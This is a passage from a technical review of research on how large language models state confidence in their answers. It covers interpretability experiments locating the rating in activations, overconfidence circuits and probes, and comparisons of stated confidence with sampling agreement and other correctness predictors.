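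Regression can control for several confounds at once. Besides length and question difficulty, the baseline should include the frequency of the answer's rarest word and a measure of how well known the subject is. Including these variables is safer than comparing a residual with a raw score, because the baseline's performance then also reflects what length predicts.

Controlling for length can remove too much if the model's doubts make its trace longer. A model may notice a problem in its solution, write more to resolve it and then state low confidence. Length then accounts for part of the link between its judgment and its rating, and a regression that controls for length removes that part. This makes the adjusted contribution of stated confidence too low as a measure of judgment, while the unadjusted one may be too high, so reporting both gives a better idea of the range. An intervention like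 the one in *U-Space* can help separate the effect of length from the effect of doubt, because padding that the researcher adds cannot be a sign of the model's own doubts.

Paraphrase swaps control for wording by changing it while keeping the meaning fixed. The researcher scores several paraphrases of the same answer, then either averages the scores or measures how much they vary. Xia and colleagues define two measures based on this idea. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence among answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures how far confidence moves when the meaning changes. For each question, it is the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups of equivalent answers, minus the average difference within the largest group.

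For example, suppose four sampled answers naming Jefferson get confidences of 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.90, and one naming Monroe gets 0.80. The average difference between the two groups is 0.10, and the average difference within the Jefferson group, counting each answer's comparison with itself, is 0.015, so sensitivity for this question is 0.085. A score based only on question difficulty has perfect stability and zero sensitivity. In Xia and colleagues' tests of ten confidence methods on 11 models, most methods were stable but had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings. Neither measure uses correctness labels, which avoids grader bias. However, sensitivity would be the same if Monroe had received 1.00 instead of 0.80. High sensitivity therefore shows that a score responds to content, but a separate test is needed to show that it responds in the right direction.

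Question difficulty needs its own control because it affects length, likelihood, agreement and stated confidence. The error rate of other models is only a rough covariate, because questions that are hard for them may be easy for the model under study. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is stricter, because it removes every difference between questions, including the popularity of the subject. In this comparison, Xia and colleagues' simulated estimator, which relied on difficulty alone, would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it would give every answer to a question the same score. Unless the researcher supplies the correct answer, as Kim and Kang did, the comparison works only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it leaves out misconceptions that the model repeats in every sample.

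## What stated confidence is computed from

A model that rates its own answer could base the rating on how predictable the words were, on an evaluation of the answer, or on something unrelated to the answer, such as a general tendency to give high numbers. Researchers can narrow these options down with statistical controls, or by changing the model's activations while it produces a rating and observing whether the rating changes. Kumaran and colleagues used both approaches and concluded that the rating reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not just token probabilities. Their evidence is stronger on where the model holds the information behind its rating than on what that information is.

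### How Gemma rates its answers

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and questions from TriviaQA. Gemma first answered each question. The researchers then showed it the question again with its answer, a newline, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes without any written reasoning. The prompt ended in "Confidence:" and each class name started with a different token, so the researchers could read the rating from a single pass through the model. Gemma answered 77.4% of 7,858 questions correctly, and its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71.

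The researchers compared two accounts of when the model computes its confidence. In the just-in-time account, the model computes it from the question and answer at the final colon, after the prompt has requested a rating. In the cached-retrieval account, the model has already computed it by the newline after the answer and retrieves it at later positions. The newline is a good place to test this because activations there depend only on the text up to that point, so the later request for a rating cannot have influenced them.

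The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show what happens when Gemma reads an answer presented as its own, but they do not directly show whether it computes the same signal during ordinary answering. Kumaran and colleagues argue that showing Gemma its answer produces the same activations at the newline as generating it. That would require all the earlier text to be identical, but the answering prompt began with the confidence instructions, whereas the rating prompt began by announcing an answer that the model had previously provided.

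### Five interventions

Activation steering tests whether a direction in the activations can change the rating. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain", then subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". Adding the resulting vector at the newline raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35, as expected if information moves from the newline to the colon. Steering the token just after the newline had no effect.

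All 50 answers used to compute the steering vector were correct, so the vector represents a difference in confidence among correct answers, not the difference between correct and incorrect ones. That difference in confidence could come from a mistaken evaluation of some answers or from the difficulty of the questions.

Activation patching tests whether the information at one position is enough to restore a rating. For 200 answers with high ratings, the researchers replaced the answer tokens' input representations with averages from other questions, and stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The newline therefore holds enough information to restore part of the rating even when the answer's own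 representations have been replaced.

The researchers used mean ablation to test whether the model needs the newline. They left the answer intact and replaced the newline's activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. This only partly disrupted the ratings, so the model normally uses the information at the newline but also has other sources.

Another possibility is that the newline stores the answer's content and later positions compute a rating from it. The researchers tested this by swapping newline activations between questions. They gave an answer with a high rating the activations from one with a low rating, or the reverse. In control swaps, the donor and recipient had similar ratings. Donors and recipients had similar lengths. Swaps between answers with different ratings moved the recipient's confidence towards the donor's, by much more than the control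 swaps disrupted it.

The swaps show that the newline carries something that affects the rating of an unrelated question, but it may not be a judgment of the donor's answer. Low-confidence donors probably come from harder questions, and a signal for "obscure subject" would transfer in the same way. Swapping between right and wrong answers that have equal ratings and come from similarly difficult questions would test more directly whether the signal concerns correctness.

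To trace the route information takes through the model, the researchers disabled attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, between chosen positions. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, which is evidence against the just-in-time account.

Blocking the link from the newline to the final colon also made no difference with the original prompt, perhaps because information could still travel through the more than 100 instruction tokens between them. With a much shorter prompt that requested a digit from 0 to 9, blocking this link changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The order of these layers is consistent with information moving from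 the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

In an experiment with the long prompt, hiding the whole answer from all later positions changed 70% of ratings. When only the newline could still attend to the answer, 40% changed. The newline is thus an important route but not the only one, and Kumaran and colleagues likewise describe cached retrieval as the dominant but not sole mechanism.

### The position that produces the answer

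Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the activations determine the probabilities for the answer's first token. They reasoned that changes at this position should affect the confidence rating if the rating were a readout of the signals that produced the answer. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on stated confidence. A linear probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the newline.

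This null result rules out a rating that depends mainly on that one position, but it is weaker evidence against a rating based on fluency. At the colon before "James Monroe", the model computes probabilities for the first token only, and it computes the probability of "Monroe" at "James". The activations at the colon also don't record which token was chosen. A model could still estimate how predictable the whole answer was by reading the answer tokens afterwards, and steering at the last answer token did change the rating.

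### Other models and tasks

The newline played a similar role when Gemma gave numbers from 0 to 100 and when it worked on mathematics problems. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, the swap experiment produced a trend that was not statistically significant. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same overall pattern, but steering had weaker effects. Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.65, so a similar mechanism does not guarantee similarly useful ratings.

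In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the newline changed the ratings, but ablating the newline did not. Probes suggest that ablation had no effect because the model could get information about the coming rating elsewhere. This information built up along the reasoning trace, and the trace's last token held about as much of it as the newline did. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which left little variation to study.

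These replications concern where the information is. The partition that compares it with token probabilities comes from Gemma's answers to trivia questions.

### What the activations add to token probabilities

To partition the variance in stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues predicted it on 3,000 questions from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first and last. The minimum alone explained 10.1% of the variance in confidence, the mean alone 8.4%, and all six together 10.0%, so the summaries largely duplicate one another. Adding the activations at the newline raised the explained variance by 38 percentage points in the best layer.

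The token probabilities came from an earlier run than the ratings. This does not explain the weak baseline, because the mean log-probability explained even less of the variance (4.9%) in ratings that Gemma gave in the same run as its answers.

The 38-point figure may well be too low. The shared penalty in the partition was fixed at 1.0, which is weak for thousands of activation features and only 2,400 training questions per fold. With a penalty tuned at another position, a probe at the newline explained about 75% of the variance. Since the six summaries explain only 10%, the activations' unique part would then be at least 65 points. The partition also worked best at layer 40, whereas the interventions at the newline worked best around layers 21 to 26, so the 38 points do not measure exactly the information that the interventions manipulated.

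Even a higher figure would not show that the rest is a judgment of the answer. Gemma's ratings in two runs correlate at 0.63, which suggests that only about 63% of the variance in a rating is stable. If so, a probe that explains 75% of the variance must be predicting at least 12 percentage points of the variance that changes with the prompt or the run. A judgment that depended only on the question and answer would not change this way.

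The baseline also left out token entropy and agreement among repeated answers. Both reflect how much probability the model gave to other answers, which the probabilities of the chosen tokens capture only in part. If Gemma lowers its rating for "Monroe" because "Jefferson" was almost as likely, the activations will predict this better than the six summaries do. The extra variance the activations explain would then be ordinary uncertainty between answers, which repeated sampling might reveal just as well.

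Some of the extra variance probably concerns correctness, though none of it has to, because the target was stated confidence. The mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness, stated confidence had 0.71, and the two correlated at only 0.29. If stated confidence were just the mean log-probability plus noise, its AUROC would be about 0.57, assuming roughly normal scores among right answers and among wrong ones.

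Stated confidence must therefore contain other information related to correctness, but that information could still be a second, noisy measure of fluency. By the earlier formula for measurement error, noise alone could explain the contribution of stated confidence only if the reliability of log-probability as a measure of fluency were below about 0.35. That value is low but not absurd, given how much Kim and Kang could change likelihood by changing the prompt. Recognising difficult questions would also produce an AUROC above 0.57. In a later study, Kumaran found that activations at the newline were more closely related to whether the model would later withhold the answer than to whether the answer was correct.

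### Confidence in whatever answer the model gave

A confidence rating can depend strongly on the answer without depending on whether the answer is correct. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and left everything else unchanged.

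They measured the effect on the model's preference for high ratings, defined as the average raw score (logit) of numbers such as 80 and 90 minus that of numbers such as 10 and 20. In cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this preference, they compared activations before and after the replacement to identify a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces a behaviour. In Qwen, the circuit was mostly in layers 24 to 35 of 36. Keeping only the top 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high ratings on two question sets.

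To test whether the circuit responds to truth, the researchers ran a control experiment with Qwen on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. The table gives their example, a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had answered with "architect".

| Substitute | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
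|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The preference fell by about the same amount whether the substitute was right, wrong or absurd. Seven to ten of the circuit's top ten components also stayed the same each time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in what the model has said, largely regardless of whether it is true.

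This conclusion is limited because all the answers in the control came from cases where inserting the truth had already lowered confidence sharply. Selecting those cases favours answers with unusually high initial ratings, so almost any substitute would probably get a lower one. In a separate analysis of the cases where the correct answer raised confidence, the researchers found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. The models therefore seem to have more than one mechanism that affects the rating, and the control covers only one of them.

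The nearly equal drops for "board game" and "politician" suggest that the rating depends on whether the answer is the model's own, rather than on how likely the answer is. A model's own answer is usually one to which it assigns high probability, so fluency could also explain a higher rating for that answer. But a rating that followed likelihood closely should fall further for "board game" than for "politician".

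A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it, even when the content stays the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares how models rate answers placed in their own turn of a conversation and in the user's turn. All the models tested gave significantly higher confidence to answers in their own turn, and were less well calibrated on them. If the models had mainly been trying to please the user, they would have given higher confidence to answers in the user's turn.

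Zhao and colleagues improved calibration by weakening the circuit. On PopQA, subtracting an overconfidence vector from the circuit's ten main components reduced Qwen's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111. Simply rescaling the ratings, with the scaling fitted to labelled answers, gave a lower error than this did in all four reported comparisons. Rescaling can lower the error without changing how the answers are ranked, so a lower error does not show that the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

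### Ratings that ignore the answer

In other cases, changing the answer barely affects the rating. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to rate different answers to the same question. They sampled up to 30 answers from the model itself for TriviaQA and used the listed options for two multiple-choice datasets. For each pair of answers, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible rating.

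They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones. They treated values up to 0.1 as similar, which is a lenient threshold. For example, if a model gives the top rating a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another, and the next rating down takes the rest, the divergence is only 0.06, although the model is clearly less sure of the second answer.

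In a second test, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens. Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and Mistral 7B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, still gave mostly high ratings. In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with averaged token representations and tested only answers with high ratings. Gemma 3 27B's confidence dropped to the lowest class once the answer was unreadable. Model size or the method of hiding the answer may explain the difference.

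Seo and colleagues' findings also seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found large drops when they replaced an answer. But Seo and colleagues compared all pairs, whereas Zhao and colleagues selected answers for which replacement had a large effect, and these cases may belong to the long tail.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports near-maximum ratings for models of about this size, which makes it difficult to tell whether a model ignores the answer or cannot express a difference. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, the default ratings barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56. Results from such models are therefore a poor guide to Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

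Smaller models can learn to use the answer when stating their confidence. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 1,000 to 2,000 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, to rate the right answer higher. The table shows the AUROC of their stated confidence for predicting correctness after this training. The training used only TriviaQA.

| Model | TriviaQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after | LogiQA, before → after |
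|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.58 |

After training, the models gave much lower ratings when padding replaced the answer, while their accuracy on the questions hardly changed. Instructing Gemma to consider its answer had raised its AUROC on TriviaQA by only about 0.01.

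Seo and colleagues regard the failure to use the answer as a primary cause of overconfidence, but one of their comparisons makes this less certain. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains ratings to match correctness without contrasting two answers to the same question. With Gemma, it achieved AUROCs of 0.83, 0.76 and 0.71 on the three question sets, all higher than ADVICE's. Contrasting answers is therefore effective for improving the ratings but not necessary for good ones.

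A model can also express uncertainty in words but not in a numerical score. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a stamp is in one of three cases and the text rules out one or two of them. If the text rules out only one, the model should be unsure where the stamp is. In such stories it was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

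The researchers then split the activations into smaller features and found 20 that promoted words such as "might". Strengthening these features led the model to reply "I don't know" in 30 of the 82 cases where it had wrongly committed to an answer, but brought only one of 241 overconfident scores below 5. The numeric prompt may be partly responsible, because it asked for confidence in the answer to a yes/no question before the model had given one, and a score of 5 could mean certainty that the stamp's location is unknown. Even so, a high score does not rule out uncertainty in the model's activations.

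### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's activations can contain a good estimate of its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly in 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. The probes for one Qwen model explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

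Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its chance of being correct separately from the confidence it will state, and that miscalibration arises because the rating does not use the accuracy information.

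A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore compared a set of ten accuracy directions with a set of ten confidence directions. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. This is better evidence that the two sets carry largely separate information. The separation was incomplete, because the most closely related combinations of the two sets still correlated at up to 0.40.

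These results concern the model's confidence before it answers, whereas Gemma rated a finished answer. The prompt asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem and told it not to solve it, so there was no answer to evaluate. The accuracy probe also used activations from before the answer. Like P(IK), both probes concern the question, so they cannot show whether the model judges a particular answer. They also do not contradict Kumaran and colleagues' account of what happens after the model answers.

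Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for confidence and accuracy match less well when the prompt asks the model to both rate its confidence and solve the problem. The cosine between them fell as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. They call this reasoning contamination. However, their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the different instructions.

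A steering experiment shows that a model's stated confidence can change while the question stays the same. The researchers presented each question with 11 variants of the instructions, some of which told the model to assume that it was probably wrong. They then subtracted the average activations for low confidence ratings from those for high ones. Adding the resulting vector raised Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

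They then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer on each question, which reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037. The steered ratings got their information about accuracy from this probe, which was trained on correctness labels. The improvement therefore shows that researchers can make the rating follow that information, but it is not evidence that the model uses it without steering.

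## What stated confidence adds to predicting correctness

A confidence rating can be useful without reflecting a separate judgment of the answer. For a developer who already knows how often repeated samples agree, the rating is useful if it improves the prediction of which answers are correct. Studies report AUROC gains ranging from zero to more than 0.10, depending on the model, the questions and the strength of the baseline.

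### Why the early comparisons disagreed

Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the stated confidence of chat models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues found stated confidence too high in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), and GPT-4's ratings had an average AUROC of only 0.627, according to *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026). The 2024 comparison by Ni and colleagues, mentioned earlier, favoured token probabilities on less common questions.

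These findings can all be true because Tian and colleagues' result concerns calibration, while the 0.627 concerns ranking. Chat training also makes the baseline easier for stated confidence to beat. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the probabilities that Gemma 3 27B gave to lettered options had a calibration error of 0.10 before chat training and 0.25 after it.

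Calibration also depends on which answers a model rates. In the same study, when six chat models rated all four options of each question, every model's stated percentages were worse calibrated than its option probabilities (0.68 against 0.25 for Gemma 3 27B). Option probabilities must add up to 1, but a model can state 90% for each of the four options.

### Combining ratings with agreement

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence and agreement together on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Each sample contained a reasoning trace, an answer and a confidence rating. Agreement was the share of samples that gave the majority answer, and stated confidence was the average rating in those samples. The combined score was the mean of the two. The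 table shows AUROCs for predicting correctness.

| Questions | Samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Science | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| Science | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

With two samples, combining the signals beat the better single signal by 0.108 in mathematics and about 0.045 elsewhere. With eight samples, the margin was 0.070 in mathematics, 0.037 in science and 0.044 in the humanities. The combination with two samples also beat either signal alone with eight, which matters because each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another long trace. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals had some weight.

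Some of this gain probably has nothing to do with judgment. Agreement produces many ties because two samples either match or don't, and the ratings can break those ties. Sampling noise also leaves room for improvement, since reliability would rise only from the 0.68 calculated earlier for five samples to 0.77 for eight. Del and colleagues found that the two signals correlated more strongly as the number of samples grew, and inferred that they converge on a shared notion of uncertainty. But averaging away the noise in two measurements of one quantity would also strengthen their correlation.

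Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a similar combination on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence alone had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for their two models, while agreement with three additional samples had 0.765 and 0.790. Since the models made only nine and eight errors, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

Which signal is stronger also depends on the questions. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) compared P(True) with semantic entropy on GPT-4.1's answers. P(True) scored much higher on the science questions in SciQ (0.895 against 0.625) but lower on the short factual questions in SimpleQA (0.632 against 0.754).

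Training can also build information from repeated samples into the rating itself. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question and computed a target confidence from their accuracy and the variety of the wrong answers. If all ten are wrong, the target is 0.25 when they are identical and 0 when they all differ. If seven are right and the other three all differ, the target is 0.74.

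Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for stating confidence close to the target, with a bonus for correct answers. Combining accuracy and semantic entropy in the target helped a little. For Llama 3 8B, the average AUROC on two question sets was 0.642 with the combined target, 0.614 with accuracy alone and 0.620 with semantic entropy alone. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.727, 0.702 and 0.656. The combined target is higher for a consistent misconception than for scattered errors, so training partly teaches the model to report how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

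### Coverage, trace geometry and stated confidence

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested stated confidence against a stronger baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B answered about 200 questions each from MedQA (US medical licensing questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The models wrote five reasoning traces per question without seeing the answer options. A separate "proposer" model, either Gemini or Claude, wrote three lists of possible answers. Combining the three answering models, three benchmarks and two proposers gave 18 settings.

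The researchers divided the evidence into three channels:

- **Coverage** measures whether the proposer's lists contain the correct answer. A judge, GPT-5 mini, compares the lists with the reference answer. The features are the average coverage, the number of usable lists and the variation in the judge's labels.
- **Trace geometry** measures how close the reasoning comes to one of the proposed answers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers compare the second-to-last 30-word window of each trace with every proposed answer and measure how far the closest one leads the runner-up. This channel also includes agreement among the five traces.
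- **Stated confidence** comes from showing the model its own reasoning and asking for a number from 0 to 100. The features are the mean, standard deviation and minimum of repeated ratings.

In likelihood-ratio tests, coverage added information to the other two channels in all 18 settings, geometry in 16 and stated confidence in only six. The next table shows the AUROCs for correctness, averaged over the six settings for each answering model.

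| Channels | Gemini | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.692 |
| Geometry | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Stated confidence | 0.615 | 0.705 | 0.552 |
| Geometry and stated confidence | 0.717 | 0.735 | 0.617 |
| Coverage and geometry | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.730 |
| All three | 0.812 | 0.803 | 0.732 |

Adding stated confidence to coverage and geometry raised the AUROC in eight settings, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in three. The median across all 18 settings fell from 0.80 to 0.78. On average, stated confidence helped for Claude, hurt slightly for Gemini and made almost no difference for Llama.

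Coverage is an unfair comparison, however, because the judge needs the reference answer to compute it, and a developer who has that answer doesn't need a confidence score. The practical comparison is between geometry alone and geometry with stated confidence. Adding stated confidence raised the average AUROC by 0.048 for Claude and 0.013 for Gemini, and lowered it by 0.012 for Llama.

Small samples also partly explain why only six of the 18 results are significant. With 200 questions and 75% accuracy, a signal must raise McFadden R² by about 0.017 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tests would often miss small contributions. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests, so six suggests a real effect in some settings, although the settings overlap. In the other 12, the contribution could be small or zero.

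Question difficulty accounts for much of what the three channels predict. When the researchers subtracted a measure of difficulty based on the other answering models, the combined AUROC fell to between 0.50, which is no better than chance, and 0.72.

Confidence ratings may predict correctness even less well on other tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify a teenager's writing. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence correlated with correctness at only 0.119, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o gave significantly higher ratings when they were wrong. Average ratings ranged from 62 to 88 across models, so a rating was a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

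### Why a good rating may add nothing

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also measured what stated confidence added to geometry when the benchmark's own options replaced the proposed answers. On MedQA with Gemini, stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.751 but added only 0.002 to geometry. On MMLU-Pro with Claude, its AUROC alone was 0.738, but it added 0.112.

Overlap between the signals can produce this pattern. Suppose geometry and stated confidence each correlate 0.4 with correctness, so that each has an R² of 0.16. If they correlate 0.9 with each other, their combined R² is 0.168. If they correlate 0.2, it is 0.267. Stated confidence alone predicts correctness equally well in both cases, but in the first it mostly repeats information already in the geometry.

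The results for questions with high geometry scores fit this explanation. Among these questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.898 for Claude on MMLU-Pro but only 0.389 for Gemini on MedQA, where wrong answers tended to receive higher stated confidence than right ones. Both figures are uncertain because the models made few errors on these questions. Geometry also predicted correctness better for Gemini on MedQA, which left less room for stated confidence to improve the prediction.

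Boubnovski Martell and colleagues recommend testing whether stated confidence helps in each new setting before using it. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, ratings tended to predict correctness better for more accurate models (rank correlation 0.71), but with so few combinations this could be chance (*p* = 0.11).

### Errors that repeated samples share

Stated confidence can add the most when a model repeats the same error across samples, because agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. Such errors are common. In one comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. In Meyer and colleagues' study, all samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight.

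Boubnovski Martell and colleagues divided wrong answers into those where at least one of five traces had reached the correct answer and those where none had. Agreement tended to be higher in the second group. The AUROC for giving that group lower scores was 0.06 to 0.20 for agreement, 0.11 to 0.39 for geometry, and 0.45 to 0.62 for stated confidence. Agreement and geometry therefore ranked the two kinds of error backwards, and the researchers conclude that only stated confidence avoids this reversal.

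This result is weak because 0.45 to 0.62 is close to chance. The group definitions also almost guarantee the reversal for agreement. If one of five traces reaches the correct answer, at most four can agree on a wrong one, but if none does, all five can. Also, every answer in this comparison is wrong, so a good predictor of correctness should give them all low scores, without necessarily ranking one group above the other.

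A more useful test is to distinguish correct answers from errors where no trace was right. Agreement was near chance on this test, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61, while stated confidence reached 0.60 to 0.77. Stated confidence can therefore catch some errors that agreement misses. Geometry did better than stated confidence in five of the six cases, but it had the advantage of comparing the traces with the benchmark's answer options.

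### Reasoning before the rating

The ratings in that study came after written reasoning, which can make them much better at predicting correctness. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, controlled how much a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrote before giving its answer and rating. If the model stopped too early, the software added "Wait," to make it continue. On 270 questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning, rose to 0.80 within the first 500 tokens and eventually reached 0.88. Semantic entropy from ten answers without reasoning also had an AUROC of 0.88.

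Reasoning can improve the ratings even when it hardly changes the answers. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on factual questions rose only from 51% to 53%, but the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 27% to 56% and the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.73. Semantic entropy used roughly the same number of tokens and did better on both, with an AUROC of 0.89 on factual questions and 0.86 on mathematics.

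Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no hidden confidence to report and must first explore alternative answers in writing. Their evidence is that a separate model could estimate very similar confidence from the reasoning trace alone. This shows that the trace contains enough information to produce the rating, but the model may also have had such information beforehand. The AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is already above chance, and Miao and Ungar found that activations contained information about accuracy that stated confidence did not reflect.

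Del and colleagues found that, after long reasoning, stated confidence and agreement between samples still worked better together than either did alone. Agreement therefore adds information even if the confidence rating summarises alternatives in the trace, which would make it resemble an agreement score computed within a single answer. With matched token budgets, long reasoning made agreement a much weaker signal for one of their models, while stated confidence remained strong.

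Telling the models to examine their uncertainty more carefully did not reliably help. In mathematics, simply asking for a rating had an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.708 when the prompt asked the model to check its reasoning and 0.694 when it asked the model to reflect on its certainty. A second pass that read the trace and checked each step had an AUROC of 0.738. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, a separate P(True) check on Gemini's answers had an AUROC of 0.507, much worse than the 0.812 for stated confidence.

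### Self-rating against another model's rating

If a rating contains self-knowledge, a model should rate its own answers better than another model of similar ability does. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were correct. They used the probability of the reply "yes" as the confidence score, as in P(True). The table shows the score's AUROC.

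| Model giving the rating | Qwen's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. The paper attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject, since Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. When the models couldn't see the answers, they were almost equally good at predicting whether Llama would get a question right, with an AUROC of 0.753 for Qwen and 0.747 for Llama.

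Fine-tuning might have obscured some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models rate one another's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best rater of all five models' answers, with an AUROC of 0.794 for its own and 0.819 to 0.844 for the others'. If we adjust for how good each rater is and how easy each model's answers are to rate, the AUROC for self-ratings is on average 0.007 lower than expected, so there is no sign that models have an advantage in rating their own answers.

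Such averages could still hide a real advantage. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On those questions, a rater that recognises what is hard for itself will also predict the other model's errors, so self-knowledge can show up clearly only on questions where one model is right and the other is wrong.

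Stated confidence also shows no consistent advantage in tests of newer models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared stated confidence with the verdict of a language-model judge for models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge had the higher AUROC in eight of 12 comparisons, stated confidence in three, and they tied in one.

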